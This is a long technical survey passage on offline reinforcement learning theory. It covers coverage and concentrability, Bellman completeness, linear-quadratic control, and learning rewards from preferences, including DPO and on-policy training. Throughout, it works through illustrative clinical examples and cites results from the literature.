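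The second method, *least-squares temporal difference learning*, solves for the fixed point directly. It needs only Σ and Σ − γΣ′ to be invertible. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if this condition fails, no method in a broad class of linear estimators can succeed, even with unlimited data.

In the intake example, both conditions depend on the feature at intake:

| Feature at intake | γΣ⁻¹Σ′ | Repeated regression | Direct solution |
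|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Converges | Works |
| 0.9 | 1 | Stays wherever it starts | Not unique |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | Diverges | Works |

In the last row, suppose the reward at intake is −0.4. The equation 0.5θ = −0.4 + 0.9θ then gives θ = 1. Repeated regression starting from 0 gives −0.8, −2.24 and −4.83, moving further from 1 each time. Solving the equation directly works, but the value it gives for the program, which nobody recorded, depends on the assumption that this value is exactly twice that of the intake visit.

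### Covering every action is not enough either

Concentrability is a stronger requirement than feature coverage because the records must contain the states and actions themselves. If it had been required for all policies, the records could not have lacked complex patients. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that concentrability and realizability together would still not be enough, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

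Their construction works like this. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient at home or refer them to one of a very large number of hospitals. Only some hospitals accept referrals, and nobody knows which. Patients at these hospitals either recover fully or don't recover. Patients at the other hospitals either recover partly or don't recover. There are two possibilities:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
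|---|---|---|
| Share of hospitals that accept referrals | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Full recoveries at those hospitals | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Partial recoveries at the other hospitals | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Worth of a partial recovery, if a full one is worth 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Full recoveries across all hospitals | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Partial recoveries across all hospitals | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Treatment at home is as good as a 3/8 chance of full recovery, so a referral is the right choice only under the second possibility.

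One-eighth of the records show the doctor's decision and, for a referral, the name of the hospital. Half show a patient at a randomly chosen hospital and the result. The remaining three-eighths show the rewards for home treatment, full recovery and no recovery. None show the reward for partial recovery, because referred patients never partially recover. Every state that a referred patient can reach is well represented, with a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. Realizability also holds. All hospitals have the same value, 1/4 under the first possibility and 1/2 under the second, so two candidate functions are enough to represent the value of every policy.

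Records from hospitals that don't accept referrals, which Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*, obscure the recovery rate that matters because the overall rates are the same in both cases. The learner can identify the right rate only by finding the same hospital in a referral record and a treatment record, which rarely happens when there are many hospitals.

With S states, any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records. This bound grows slowly, reaching only about 100 for a million states, ignoring constant factors. But it rules out any guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of states, which can be unlimited if the state includes continuous measurements.

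In this example, the records include states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues also prove that when real policies produced the records, the number of records needed must grow with a power of the number of states, or exponentially with either the concentrability coefficient or 1/(1 − γ).

Both results assume that each record is a separate transition. A hospital that links its records could follow each referred patient to the final outcome and calculate the recovery rate. Che reports a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues that complete trajectories are enough when they cover every policy and every policy's value is linear. The learner can then use the rewards recorded over several steps instead of an estimate at each step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound is C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories, where C is the concentrability coefficient. For d = H = 10, that is 100 billion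 even with C = 1 and ε = 1, far more than the 10 million in Wang and colleagues' lower bound. The polynomial bound is the smaller of the two only in larger problems, although the number of trajectories needed may be much lower than this bound.

### How Bellman completeness stops the growth

Realizability requires the class of functions to contain the true value function. *Bellman completeness* also requires that calculating one step backward from any function in the class, even a wrong one, gives a function that is in the class.

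The example with complex patients satisfies only realizability. Suppose the estimate for a complex patient at the last visit is too high by 0.02. Every patient who gets the aggressive treatment at the second visit will be complex at the last visit, so a correct backward step would raise all their values by 0.02, including those of patients who are already complex. No linear function can do that, because it must give complex patients twice the average value of the other four types. The regression fits those four types, which are the ones in the records, and therefore raises the value for complex patients by 0.04.

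If the class is complete, it contains the correct result of each backward step. With good feature coverage, the regression finds that result even for unrecorded patients, apart from new noise. A backward step averages over next states, so it can't increase the largest error. Errors from successive regressions therefore add up instead of multiplying. For example, ten regressions that each add at most 0.02 add at most 0.2 in total. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a polynomial number of records is enough when there is feature coverage and the class is complete for the policy under evaluation. Perdomo and colleagues show that completeness always satisfies their condition for repeated regression.

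Completeness is hard to achieve because adding functions to a class can destroy it. A class that contains only a policy's true value function is complete for that policy, since a backward step leaves this function unchanged. Adding another function breaks completeness unless the class also contains the result of applying a backward step to that function. Mao (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions*, notes that this contradicts the usual intuition from supervised learning that a richer class does at least as well given enough data. Adding features to make realizability more plausible may therefore make completeness less plausible.

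### Completeness when the records cover one policy

The results so far assume broad coverage. In practice, the records often cover only one good policy, and the learner needs pessimism. Linear Bellman completeness is still enough. This condition means that a backward step that picks the best next action keeps linear functions linear. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that does about as well as any policy whose average feature vectors the records cover. The analysis assumes that rewards are deterministic and linear in the features.

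A pessimistic learner has to evaluate policies that don't always pick the action with the highest estimated value. It also can't simply subtract a penalty from each value, because the result may no longer be linear. Golowich and Moitra show that completeness also holds for all *linear policies*, which choose the action with the highest score φᵀw for some fixed vector w. By assumption, the average of the highest next score is a linear function of the current features for every w. If w changes slightly, that average changes in proportion to the features of the chosen next actions. The average next features are therefore linear in the current features, so evaluating a linear policy always gives a linear value function. The learner can then look for a policy that does well under the lowest linear value function consistent with the records.

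Small violations of completeness can cause much larger losses. If a backward step can land up to ε outside the class, the loss can be on the order of √ε, so a violation of 0.0001 can produce a loss of about 0.01. Golowich and Moitra prove that no offline algorithm can avoid this square-root dependence, even with two features and two steps. A learner that can choose its own data can keep the loss proportional to ε.

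Completeness doesn't have the same effect for general classes of functions. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that learning can still fail when the class is complete and contains the best policy's value function, and the records cover that policy.

In the paper's example, a doctor chooses between two referrals. One leads, through a large group of hospitals, to a condition where the usual treatment earns 1. The other leads, through a different group, to a condition where the usual treatment earns 0. The second condition also has two untried treatments. One would earn 1 and the other −2, but the records don't show which. The best achievable value is 1 for both conditions, so the optimal value function assigns 1 to every hospital and can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

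A cautious doctor wants the first condition because it is the only one where it is safe to expect a reward of 1. The referral that leads to it also has a slightly higher immediate reward, by Δ on average. The learner can identify this referral by detecting that difference, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or by finding the same hospital in two kinds of record, which takes about √S records. Otherwise it must guess, and guessing loses about 0.5 on average, however small Δ is.

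The value of the cautious policy is 1 for one group of hospitals and 0 for the other, and no function in the class represents these values. Golowich and Moitra show that a linear class can represent the values of linear policies. Liu and colleagues find that learning is possible in general classes if the best action in every state beats the others by a clear margin, or if the goal includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy.

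The following table extends one by Che. "Enough" means the required number of records grows at most polynomially with the number of features, the horizon, the coverage coefficient and the accuracy, and doesn't depend on the number of states. For general classes, the logarithm of the number of functions replaces the number of features.

| What the class contains | What the records cover | Form of the records | Enough? |
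|---|---|---|---|
| The value of every policy | Every feature direction | Separate transitions | No |
| The value of every policy | Every policy | Separate transitions | No |
| The value of every policy, in a linear class | Every policy | Complete trajectories | Yes |
| The result of every backward step | Every policy | Separate transitions | Yes |
| The result of every backward step, in a linear class | One policy | Separate transitions | Yes, to do about as well as that policy |
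| The best policy's value and the result of every backward step, in a general class | The best policy | Either | No, without a margin or a penalty |
| The value of one policy | That policy | Complete trajectories | No |

### Why excitation is enough in linear-quadratic control

Control engineers also want long-run values, and in the earlier sections a rank condition was enough to determine them. The exponential growth is absent for two reasons.

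One is that quadratic functions are complete for linear rules. In the clinic with x⁺ = ax + bu and cost x² + u², take any guess wx² for the future cost. One step backward gives

x² + u² + w(ax + bu)² = (1 + a²w)x² + 2abw xu + (1 + b²w)u².

Whether or not w is right, the result is a combination of x², xu and u², and it becomes a multiple of x² again when u = −gx. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) states that every linear rule has a quadratic value function, plus a constant if there is noise. Under the recorded rule u = −0.7x, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the next deviation is half the current one. An error of 0.01 in w therefore shrinks to 0.0025 after one backward step, whereas the error doubled in the example with complex patients.

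This route requires more varied records than identifying the system does. The features are now pairwise products of the state variables and inputs, and there are (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2 of them for n state variables and m inputs. *Model-Free Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Linear Quadratic Problems with Regime Switching* (2026) requires the recorded products to have this rank, a condition it calls persistent excitation. For seven state variables and three inputs, the required rank is 55, while estimating A and B requires only rank 10. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) makes the same comparison and avoids the stricter requirement. A continuous-time method in *On the System Theoretic Offline Learning of Continuous-Time LQR with Exogenous Disturbances* (2025) needs rank n(n + 1)/2 + nm, which is 49 in this case, and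 must start from a stabilizing rule.

The other reason is that the engineer doesn't have to learn values from records. The next state is measured, so the engineer can estimate A and B by ordinary regression with H = 1, for which the earlier rank condition is enough. If the cost is known, the engineer can then calculate the values from A and B. For example, the clinic's rule u = −gx has a long-run cost of (1 + g²)/(1 − (a − bg)²) times x², including for patients unlike any in the records.

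In a linear Markov decision process (*linear MDP*), the rewards and all transition probabilities are linear in the features, so one backward step from any function, linear or not, gives a linear function. In Wang and colleagues' problem, only the values are linear, so we can infer much less about where an unrecorded patient will go next.

### Where this explanation stops

Even in the linear-quadratic case, small errors can have large effects when a rule barely stabilizes the system. If the clinic overestimates b by 1 percent, its cost estimate for the recorded rule is off by about 1 percent. For the rule u = −0.21x, under which the deviation shrinks by only 1 percent per visit, the same error lowers the estimate from about 52x² to 43x². If the clinic instead estimates a as 1.21 rather than 1.2, the estimated cost of this rule is infinite.

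Completeness keeps the values quadratic, but they still grow exponentially under rules that don't stabilize the system. Without treatment, the clinic's deviation grows by 20 percent per visit, so its square is about 1,470 times as large after 20 visits. The bound on the size of these functions in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) is therefore exponential in H.

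Completeness can also fail when the learner picks the best next action instead of following a given rule. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) proves completeness in this case only for quadratic functions with a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that the quadratic part is never negative. A noisy estimate may violate this condition. If the estimated cost is x² − u², larger corrections u always lower it, so the backward step has no finite minimum.

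A clinic may care about the chance of a very bad outcome as well as the average cost. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) gives a complete class for estimating the whole distribution of returns under a linear rule. But it leaves open whether any class of limited complexity is complete for two standard methods of estimating distributions.

The main limit in practice is that real rules are often not linear. Insulin lowers glucose but cannot raise it, so a clinician can't apply u = −0.7x on both sides of the target. When the dose cannot go below zero, the value function is generally no longer quadratic, and regression on x², xu and u² is no longer protected against growing errors. If the response to insulin is still linear, the clinic can estimate a and b from the same records and calculate the limited rule's long-run value by simulation. If the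 response is not linear either, full-rank records no longer guarantee a correct model or value.

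## What can comparisons and outcome labels reveal about a reward?

The last two sections assumed that the records include a reward for every visit. If the records contain only outcome labels or comparisons of whole trajectories, the learner has to infer how much each action contributed.

### From preferences to differences in reward

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the usual way to describe their choices, assumes that a reviewer prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ with probability

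σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and R is the return. Earlier, we compared a treated patient, with a return of 1.71 − k, and an untreated patient, with a return of 0. A perfectly consistent reviewer's verdict showed only that k was at most 1.71. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reviewer with k = 0.2 would prefer the first trajectory 82 percent of the time. If we observe that percentage over many comparisons, we can work backward: the difference in returns is log(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.5, so k is about 0.2. As with experts who choose at random, the inconsistency reveals how much better one option is.

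*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that comparisons identify a reward only up to an additive constant. If reviewers only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant, according to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026). These constants don't matter for a chatbot, which never has to choose between prompts, but they would matter for a clinic that had compared treatments only within each type of patient and now had to decide which type to admit.

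### Which differences do the comparisons cover?

Suppose that a trajectory's return is φᵀθ, where φ is its feature vector. A comparison depends on θ only through the difference x between the two feature vectors. The matrix that matters is therefore the average outer product of the differences,

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where N is the number of comparisons. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed a pessimistic learner for this case. As Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result, the learner comes within ε of a target policy after a number of comparisons on the order of

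C² e⁴ᴹ d log(1/δ)/ε², with C² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Here d is the number of features, M is a bound on the size of any return, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The vector v is the difference between the average features of the target policy and those of a reference policy. The coverage measure is the one we used for recorded rewards, with feature differences in place of features.

That change can lose information. Suppose every patient in the records gets drug B, and reviewers compare patients who also get drug A with patients who don't. The feature vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the clinic had measured how far each patient's glucose fell, it could determine both drugs' effects from these two kinds of patient. But the difference between the vectors is always (1, 0), so no number of these comparisons can reveal the weight of drug B. The table shows C² for 100 such comparisons, and again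 after adding one comparison of drug B with no treatment.

| Decision | v | C² with 100 comparisons | C² with the extra one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to add drug A to drug B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.01 |
| Drug B or no treatment | (0, 1) | Infinite | 101 |
| Drug A or drug B | (1, −1) | Infinite | 102 |

The original records work very well for the first decision but don't help with the other two. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* describes a similar requirement for language models. A varied pool of responses is not enough if the pairs that reviewers see leave out informative directions.

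Comparisons also reveal little about how much better one trajectory is when it is obviously better, and the factor e⁴ᴹ reflects this weakness. Reviewers pick the better trajectory 99.3 percent of the time if the returns differ by 5 and 99.8 percent if they differ by 6. Estimating a difference near 5 to a given precision takes about 38 times as many comparisons as estimating one near 0.

### When reviewers don't fit the model

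The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale of the reward by assuming a fixed amount of randomness in reviewers' choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons no longer determine the scale. The paper resolves this by also asking reviewers whether each response exceeds two fixed thresholds, t₁ and t₂. If each response's quality is normally distributed, the answers determine (μ − t₁)/s and (μ − t₂)/s, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, μ and s.

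Reviewers may also fail to notice a difference. If they prefer one response 60 percent of the time, it may be better by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. It could also be better by 4 if reviewers skim the text and give the difference a tenth of its proper weight. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if attention can vary from pair to pair, any reward function that ranks every compared pair correctly fits the same data. If reviewers may also have default choices, any reward function can fit. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind won't show which one is right.

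Pairwise comparisons also can't show whether people who like one response tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking reviewers to choose the best of three responses is enough to identify such correlations.

### Choosing a policy from comparisons

Zhan and colleagues extend the pessimistic approach to rewards that need not be linear. When the transition probabilities are known, their algorithm has three steps:

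1. Find the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable.
2. Keep every reward function that makes them almost as probable.
3. For each policy, find the smallest advantage over a reference policy that any of these reward functions allows. Choose the policy for which this number is largest.

We need the reference policy because the lowest plausible value of a single policy would depend on the unknown constant. Subtracting the reference policy's value cancels that constant. If the reference is the behavior that produced the records, then with high probability the chosen policy does at least as well.

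Step 3 is usually too hard to compute. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces the set of reward functions with a penalty. The method trains one model to find rewards under which the policy does badly, with a penalty for departing from the most likely reward differences, and trains the policy to do well under those rewards. On simulated control tasks, it performed about as well as the best existing methods.

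Both guarantees depend on how well the records cover whole trajectories. The *trajectory concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its frequency in the records. It can be very large even when the records cover every state and action well. In the earlier example of importance sampling over 20 visits, it is about a million, although the ordinary concentrability coefficient is 2.

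### When covering every visit is not enough

Zhan and colleagues prove that a finite ordinary coefficient cannot always replace the trajectory coefficient. A simple version of their example has two visits, two treatments and patients whose state never changes. Half the recorded patients get a mild treatment and then an aggressive one, and the other half get them in the opposite order. The reward is either 1 for each mild treatment and 0 for each aggressive one, or the reverse.

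| Return | Mild, then aggressive | Aggressive, then mild | Mild twice | Aggressive twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the mild treatment works | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| If the aggressive treatment works | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the records | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Every recorded trajectory earns 1 in both cases, so reviewers choose between trajectories with equal probability, and neither their choices nor the measured returns can show which treatment works. Yet each treatment makes up half the records at each visit, so the ordinary coefficient of every policy is at most 2. Any learner falls at least 1 short of the best possible return of 2 in one of the two cases.

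Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, seem to prove the opposite. They show that on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough when each has a single outcome label whose average is the return, where H is the number of steps and C is the ordinary coefficient of the best policy. For comparisons, they get the same leading dependence on H and C, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model.

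The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about where the trajectories come from. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories. Ren and Xie assume that every trajectory is an independent run of one behavior policy, which chooses actions using only the current state and the step number. No such policy could have produced the records in the table. If a clinician sometimes chose each treatment at every visit, regardless of the previous visit, some patients would get the mild treatment twice and others the aggressive treatment twice, and their returns of 2 or 0 would show which treatment works.

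This assumption can easily fail. If two clinics each follow a fixed protocol, one starting with the mild treatment and the other with the aggressive one, their pooled records look exactly like the table. If an analyst added the previous treatment to the state, a single policy could have produced the records. But no patient in the records gets the mild treatment twice, so the coefficient for giving it twice would be infinite.

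### Why independent choices help

The underlying argument comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). Suppose the learner's estimated reward is too high by 1 for the mild treatment and too low by 1 for the aggressive one. In the table, these errors cancel in every recorded trajectory. If the clinician instead chooses at random at each visit, half the patients get the same treatment twice. The estimated returns for those patients are wrong by 2, so the learner can detect the error from the records.

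In general, once we know a patient's state at a visit, what happened before the visit is independent of what happens after it. If the errors before that visit vary from patient to patient, later errors can't reliably cancel them, so the total error must vary too. Jia and colleagues conclude that the average squared error in the return under a new policy is at most about H³C times the average squared error in the records, ignoring logarithmic factors.

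The learner may still not know the reward for each visit. Moving one unit of reward from the first visit to the second, for every treatment, does not change any patient's return. Potential shaping creates the same ambiguity, which does not affect the choice of policy in the same environment.

Jia and colleagues use this result to fill in missing rewards. They fit a reward function to the returns in half the data, use it to label every step in the other half, then run any standard offline algorithm. This simple version needs records that cover every policy the algorithm might choose, but a pessimistic version only needs them to cover the best policy.

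### What a single label costs

Ren and Xie's algorithm alternates between two steps. The first searches for rewards and a value function that make the current policy compare poorly with the recorded behavior, while fitting the outcome labels and the backward value calculation. The second shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimated values. The class of value functions must be complete, in the sense of the previous section, for every candidate reward function.

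No algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² trajectories by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even with one state per step, two actions and a coefficient of at most 2. With a reward recorded at every step, the lower bound is H³/ε², so having only one label per trajectory multiplies the number needed by about H, or roughly ten for a ten-step task. The increase comes from noise in the label, which can be about as large as the largest possible return, H, so n trajectories determine the effect of each action only to within about H/√n. Over H steps, such errors can add up to a loss of H²/√n.

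These results assume that the goal is a sum of rewards. A yes-or-no label fits this assumption if each action adds its own amount to the chance of success, but not if success requires every action to be right.

Suppose a patient recovers only if the clinician makes the right choice between two options at each of 20 visits. If clinicians choose at random, about one patient in a million recovers, and all other labels are 0. Ren and Xie prove that for goals of this kind, any learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, where H is the number of visits, even with a coefficient of 2. For H = 20, their bound is at least 262,000 trajectories to bring the expected loss below one-eighth of the value of a recovery. If the label instead gave the number of right choices, 21 suitably varied trajectories would be enough, because the learner would have to determine only 20 differences and one constant.

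Records from a skilled clinician would largely avoid this problem. A clinician with a 95 percent chance of making the right choice at each visit would succeed with 36 percent of patients, and one recorded success is enough because others can copy it. The perfect policy's trajectory coefficient is then 2.8, compared with about a million when clinicians choose at random. Ren and Xie also identify goals between a sum and all-or-nothing success for which a polynomial number of trajectories is enough. The main requirement is that different rewards for individual steps produce clearly different outcomes.

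### Comparisons in language models

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues point out that covering every state and action then essentially means covering whole responses. Covering individual steps therefore no longer has an advantage over covering whole responses, and much of the theory treats a response as a single action.

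There are two common ways to train on comparisons. One is to fit a reward model and then train the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, usually the language model before this training. This requires new responses from the language model but no new human judgments.

The other method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), skips the reward model. The best policy π for the penalized goal satisfies

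r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

for each prompt x and response y, where π_ref is the reference policy. This resembles the earlier formula for an entropy-regularized expert. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons. The constant c(x) cancels.

Early work often described the two methods as equivalent. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) showed that the methods need different coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, and that reviewers like A and B equally. The comparisons determine only the ratio of A's probability to B's. DPO therefore can't distinguish the sensible policy, which keeps A and B at 0.5 each, from one that gives them 0.05 each and produces C 90 percent of the time.

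Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the learner also knows the constant. With β = 1, an error of −0.1 in the implied rewards of both A and B gives each a probability of 0.45 and leaves almost 0.10 for C. The divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the penalized goal is −∞. DPO therefore needs records that cover every policy.

A reward model with a penalty on divergence from the reference policy avoids this failure if its rewards are bounded. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales, so the probability of C stays at 0. If all estimated rewards lie between −R and R, the divergence is at most 2R/β, so the records only have to cover policies within that divergence of the reference.

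Even this weaker condition can be demanding. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1 and rewards between −1 and 1, training could make a response up to e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as likely as before. The theorem then allows an error large enough to make its guarantee useless.

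Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method that adds the missing penalty to DPO, using new, unlabeled responses. They trained two small models to summarize posts and used GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model and method | Win rate | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
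| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The hybrid stayed closer to the reference and won more often, as the theory suggests, although the experiment didn't measure coverage directly.

Features can make up for missing responses, as they did for missing drug combinations. In an example from Song and colleagues, responses A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one-third. Suppose reviewers compare only A and B and prefer B 73 percent of the time, which implies a reward difference of 1. The linear model then implies that C's reward is 1 higher than B's. With β = 1, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both recorded responses become less likely, even B, which reviewers preferred. This is right if the features are right, but comparisons between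 A and B can't confirm that C is any good.

### What new comparisons change

So far, the comparisons have stayed fixed while the policy changes. In *on-policy* training, the current model generates new pairs of responses each round, somebody labels them, and the model trains on the labels. Kim and colleagues analyze how much this helps when the best policy depends on a linear combination of known features.

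Let C measure how much less well the starting policy's responses cover the relevant feature differences than the best policy's would. Kim and colleagues prove that learning the best policy's parameters to within ε can take on the order of C/ε² comparisons when all the responses compared come from the starting policy. On-policy DPO needs only about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R bounds the size of the parameters. For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 40,000 comparisons instead of a million, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

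Both methods need about C comparisons to make a useful start. After that, the on-policy learner's responses are closer to those of the best policy, so its next batch of comparisons is more informative. Poor coverage continues to increase the number of comparisons the offline learner needs for each improvement in precision.

Kim and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model, using labels from a reward model instead of people. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers.

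| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 52.5 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 57.2 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8 | 53.6 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2 | 54.9 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4 | 55.5 |

On-policy training overtook offline training on the chat benchmark in the second round but stayed behind on TruthfulQA. In a separate summarization experiment, offline DPO stopped improving after its first pass, while on-policy DPO made significant gains over five rounds. But the on-policy model got new labels in every round, while the offline model reused its first batch, so the results don't separate the benefit of better coverage from the benefit of more labels.

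New comparisons also can't correct a biased judge. The theory assumes that the labels follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if they don't, the model converges to the preferences of whoever provides the labels.

### Low error on the records, high regret in use

Developers often check a reward model by measuring its error on held-out comparisons or responses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low error on such data can coexist with high *regret*, the amount by which a policy's value falls short of the best policy's.

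Suppose a chatbot's ordinary responses all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. One recorded response in 10,000 is dangerous and has a true reward of −9, but the model scores it +1. The squared error for that response is 100, so the mean squared error over the records is only 0.01. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward always chooses the dangerous response, and its regret is 9.

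A penalty for leaving the reference policy may not prevent this. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the dangerous response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the others, which raises its probability from 0.01 percent to 69 percent. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist more generally with this kind of regularization.

They also prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret. What counts as sufficient depends on the records. Let ε be the average squared error in the records, and suppose that no policy's concentrability coefficient exceeds C. The average error under any policy is then at most √(Cε). The regret comes from underestimating the best policy and overestimating the chosen one, so

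regret ≤ 2√(Cε).

Regret is guaranteed to be at most L if the average squared error ε is at most L²/(4C). In the example, C is 10,000, so this bound guarantees a regret of at most 1 only when ε is at most 0.000025, which is 1/400 of the actual error. If the dangerous response were missing from the records, C would be infinite, and even a very low error on the records would not guarantee low regret.

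This explains how both of Fluri and colleagues' results can be true. When records cover every policy, a low enough error is safe, but how low it must be depends on the records. No fixed error is safe for all records, because a dangerous response can always be rare enough to hardly affect the average.

When the learner has only comparisons, the error concerns pairs of responses, and either response in a pair may be rare. Song and colleagues' bound for DPO is therefore of order C√ε instead of √(Cε). Pessimism would relax the coverage requirement, but Song and colleagues consider Zhan and colleagues' version too hard to compute for language models.

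## How can one test the records, and what can be added at low risk?

A guarantee that depends on coverage is useful only if one can find out what the records cover. Part of the answer can be calculated from the records, but the rest depends on what untried actions would do or on facts that nobody wrote down.

### What an analyst can calculate

Once the features are chosen, an analyst can compute the rank and smallest singular value of the stored regressors from the records alone. Hakke, Boker and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, report this check for a simulated hurricane response. A communication agency, a power utility and an emergency medical service learn how to deploy resources in a model community with ten state variables. Each agency's value function is a weighted sum of 66 functions: a constant, the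 ten variables, and their 55 squares and pairwise products. The run has 17 time steps and each step adds one regressor, so the regressors can span at most 17 of the 66 dimensions. The measured rank was 17, and the smallest eigenvalue was numerically zero.

One of the 49 missing directions, the weight on the constant function, is harmless. The regressor contains each function's rate of change, which is zero for a constant, so no experiment could determine that weight, and the policies don't use it. The other 48 would need more varied data. Hakke and colleagues take the fall in Bellman errors during the run as a sign that the data covered the directions that matter. But those errors come from states along the path, so they can't show whether the value functions are right elsewhere. The learned policies reduced average fear in the model by 70 percent, while a tuned rule that responds in proportion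 to fear and to shortages reduced it by 86 percent at a lower total cost.

When the Gram matrix G lacks full rank, an analyst can still measure how well the records cover a particular direction v. One of the measures Steier recommends is the *ridge leverage score*, vᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹v, where λ is a small positive number. For the clinic with 100 patients on both drugs, with λ = 1, the score for the combined effect, (1, 1), is 0.01, compared with 2 if there were no records. The score for the difference between the drugs, (1, −1), is 2 with or without the records.

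Concentrability can't be computed from the records alone. Its denominator is a frequency counted from the records, but its numerator is the policy's occupancy, which depends on where the policy would lead. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 recorded visits, and in 10 of them a patient with high glucose kept the same dose. If glucose stayed high all ten times, the natural estimate is that it never recovers without a higher dose, so the policy of never raising the dose has a coefficient of 100. But if the true chance of recovering by the next visit were 26 percent, ten failures in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time. The policy's occupancy for keeping the dose when glucose is high would then be 0.3 instead of 1, and the coefficient would be 30.

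Bellman completeness is also rarely checkable in practice, according to Steier. A partial test is to fit value functions to some of the data and see whether their Bellman errors on the rest grow with the horizon. Growing errors suggest that the features are wrong. Small errors are weaker evidence that the features are right, because the test covers only states like the recorded ones.

### Does counting coverage predict performance?

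A simpler measure is the number of different state-action pairs in the records. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) compared this count with the quality of the recorded behavior in factory scheduling, where the goal is to assign operations to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. They trained the same offline algorithm on schedules from simple dispatching rules, from a genetic algorithm (which repeatedly recombines the best schedules found so far), from both, and from random choices.

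| Source of the schedules | Different pairs, relative to dispatching rules | Average quality, from 0 to 1 | Learned policy's time above the best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Both | 4.0 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 7.7 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

Across these datasets and some variants, coverage had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the excess time (p = 0.0006), so broader records tended to accompany better schedules. For quality, the correlation was only 0.16 (p = 0.71). Even the best random schedules took 28 percent longer than the best known ones, so the learner did much better than its data.

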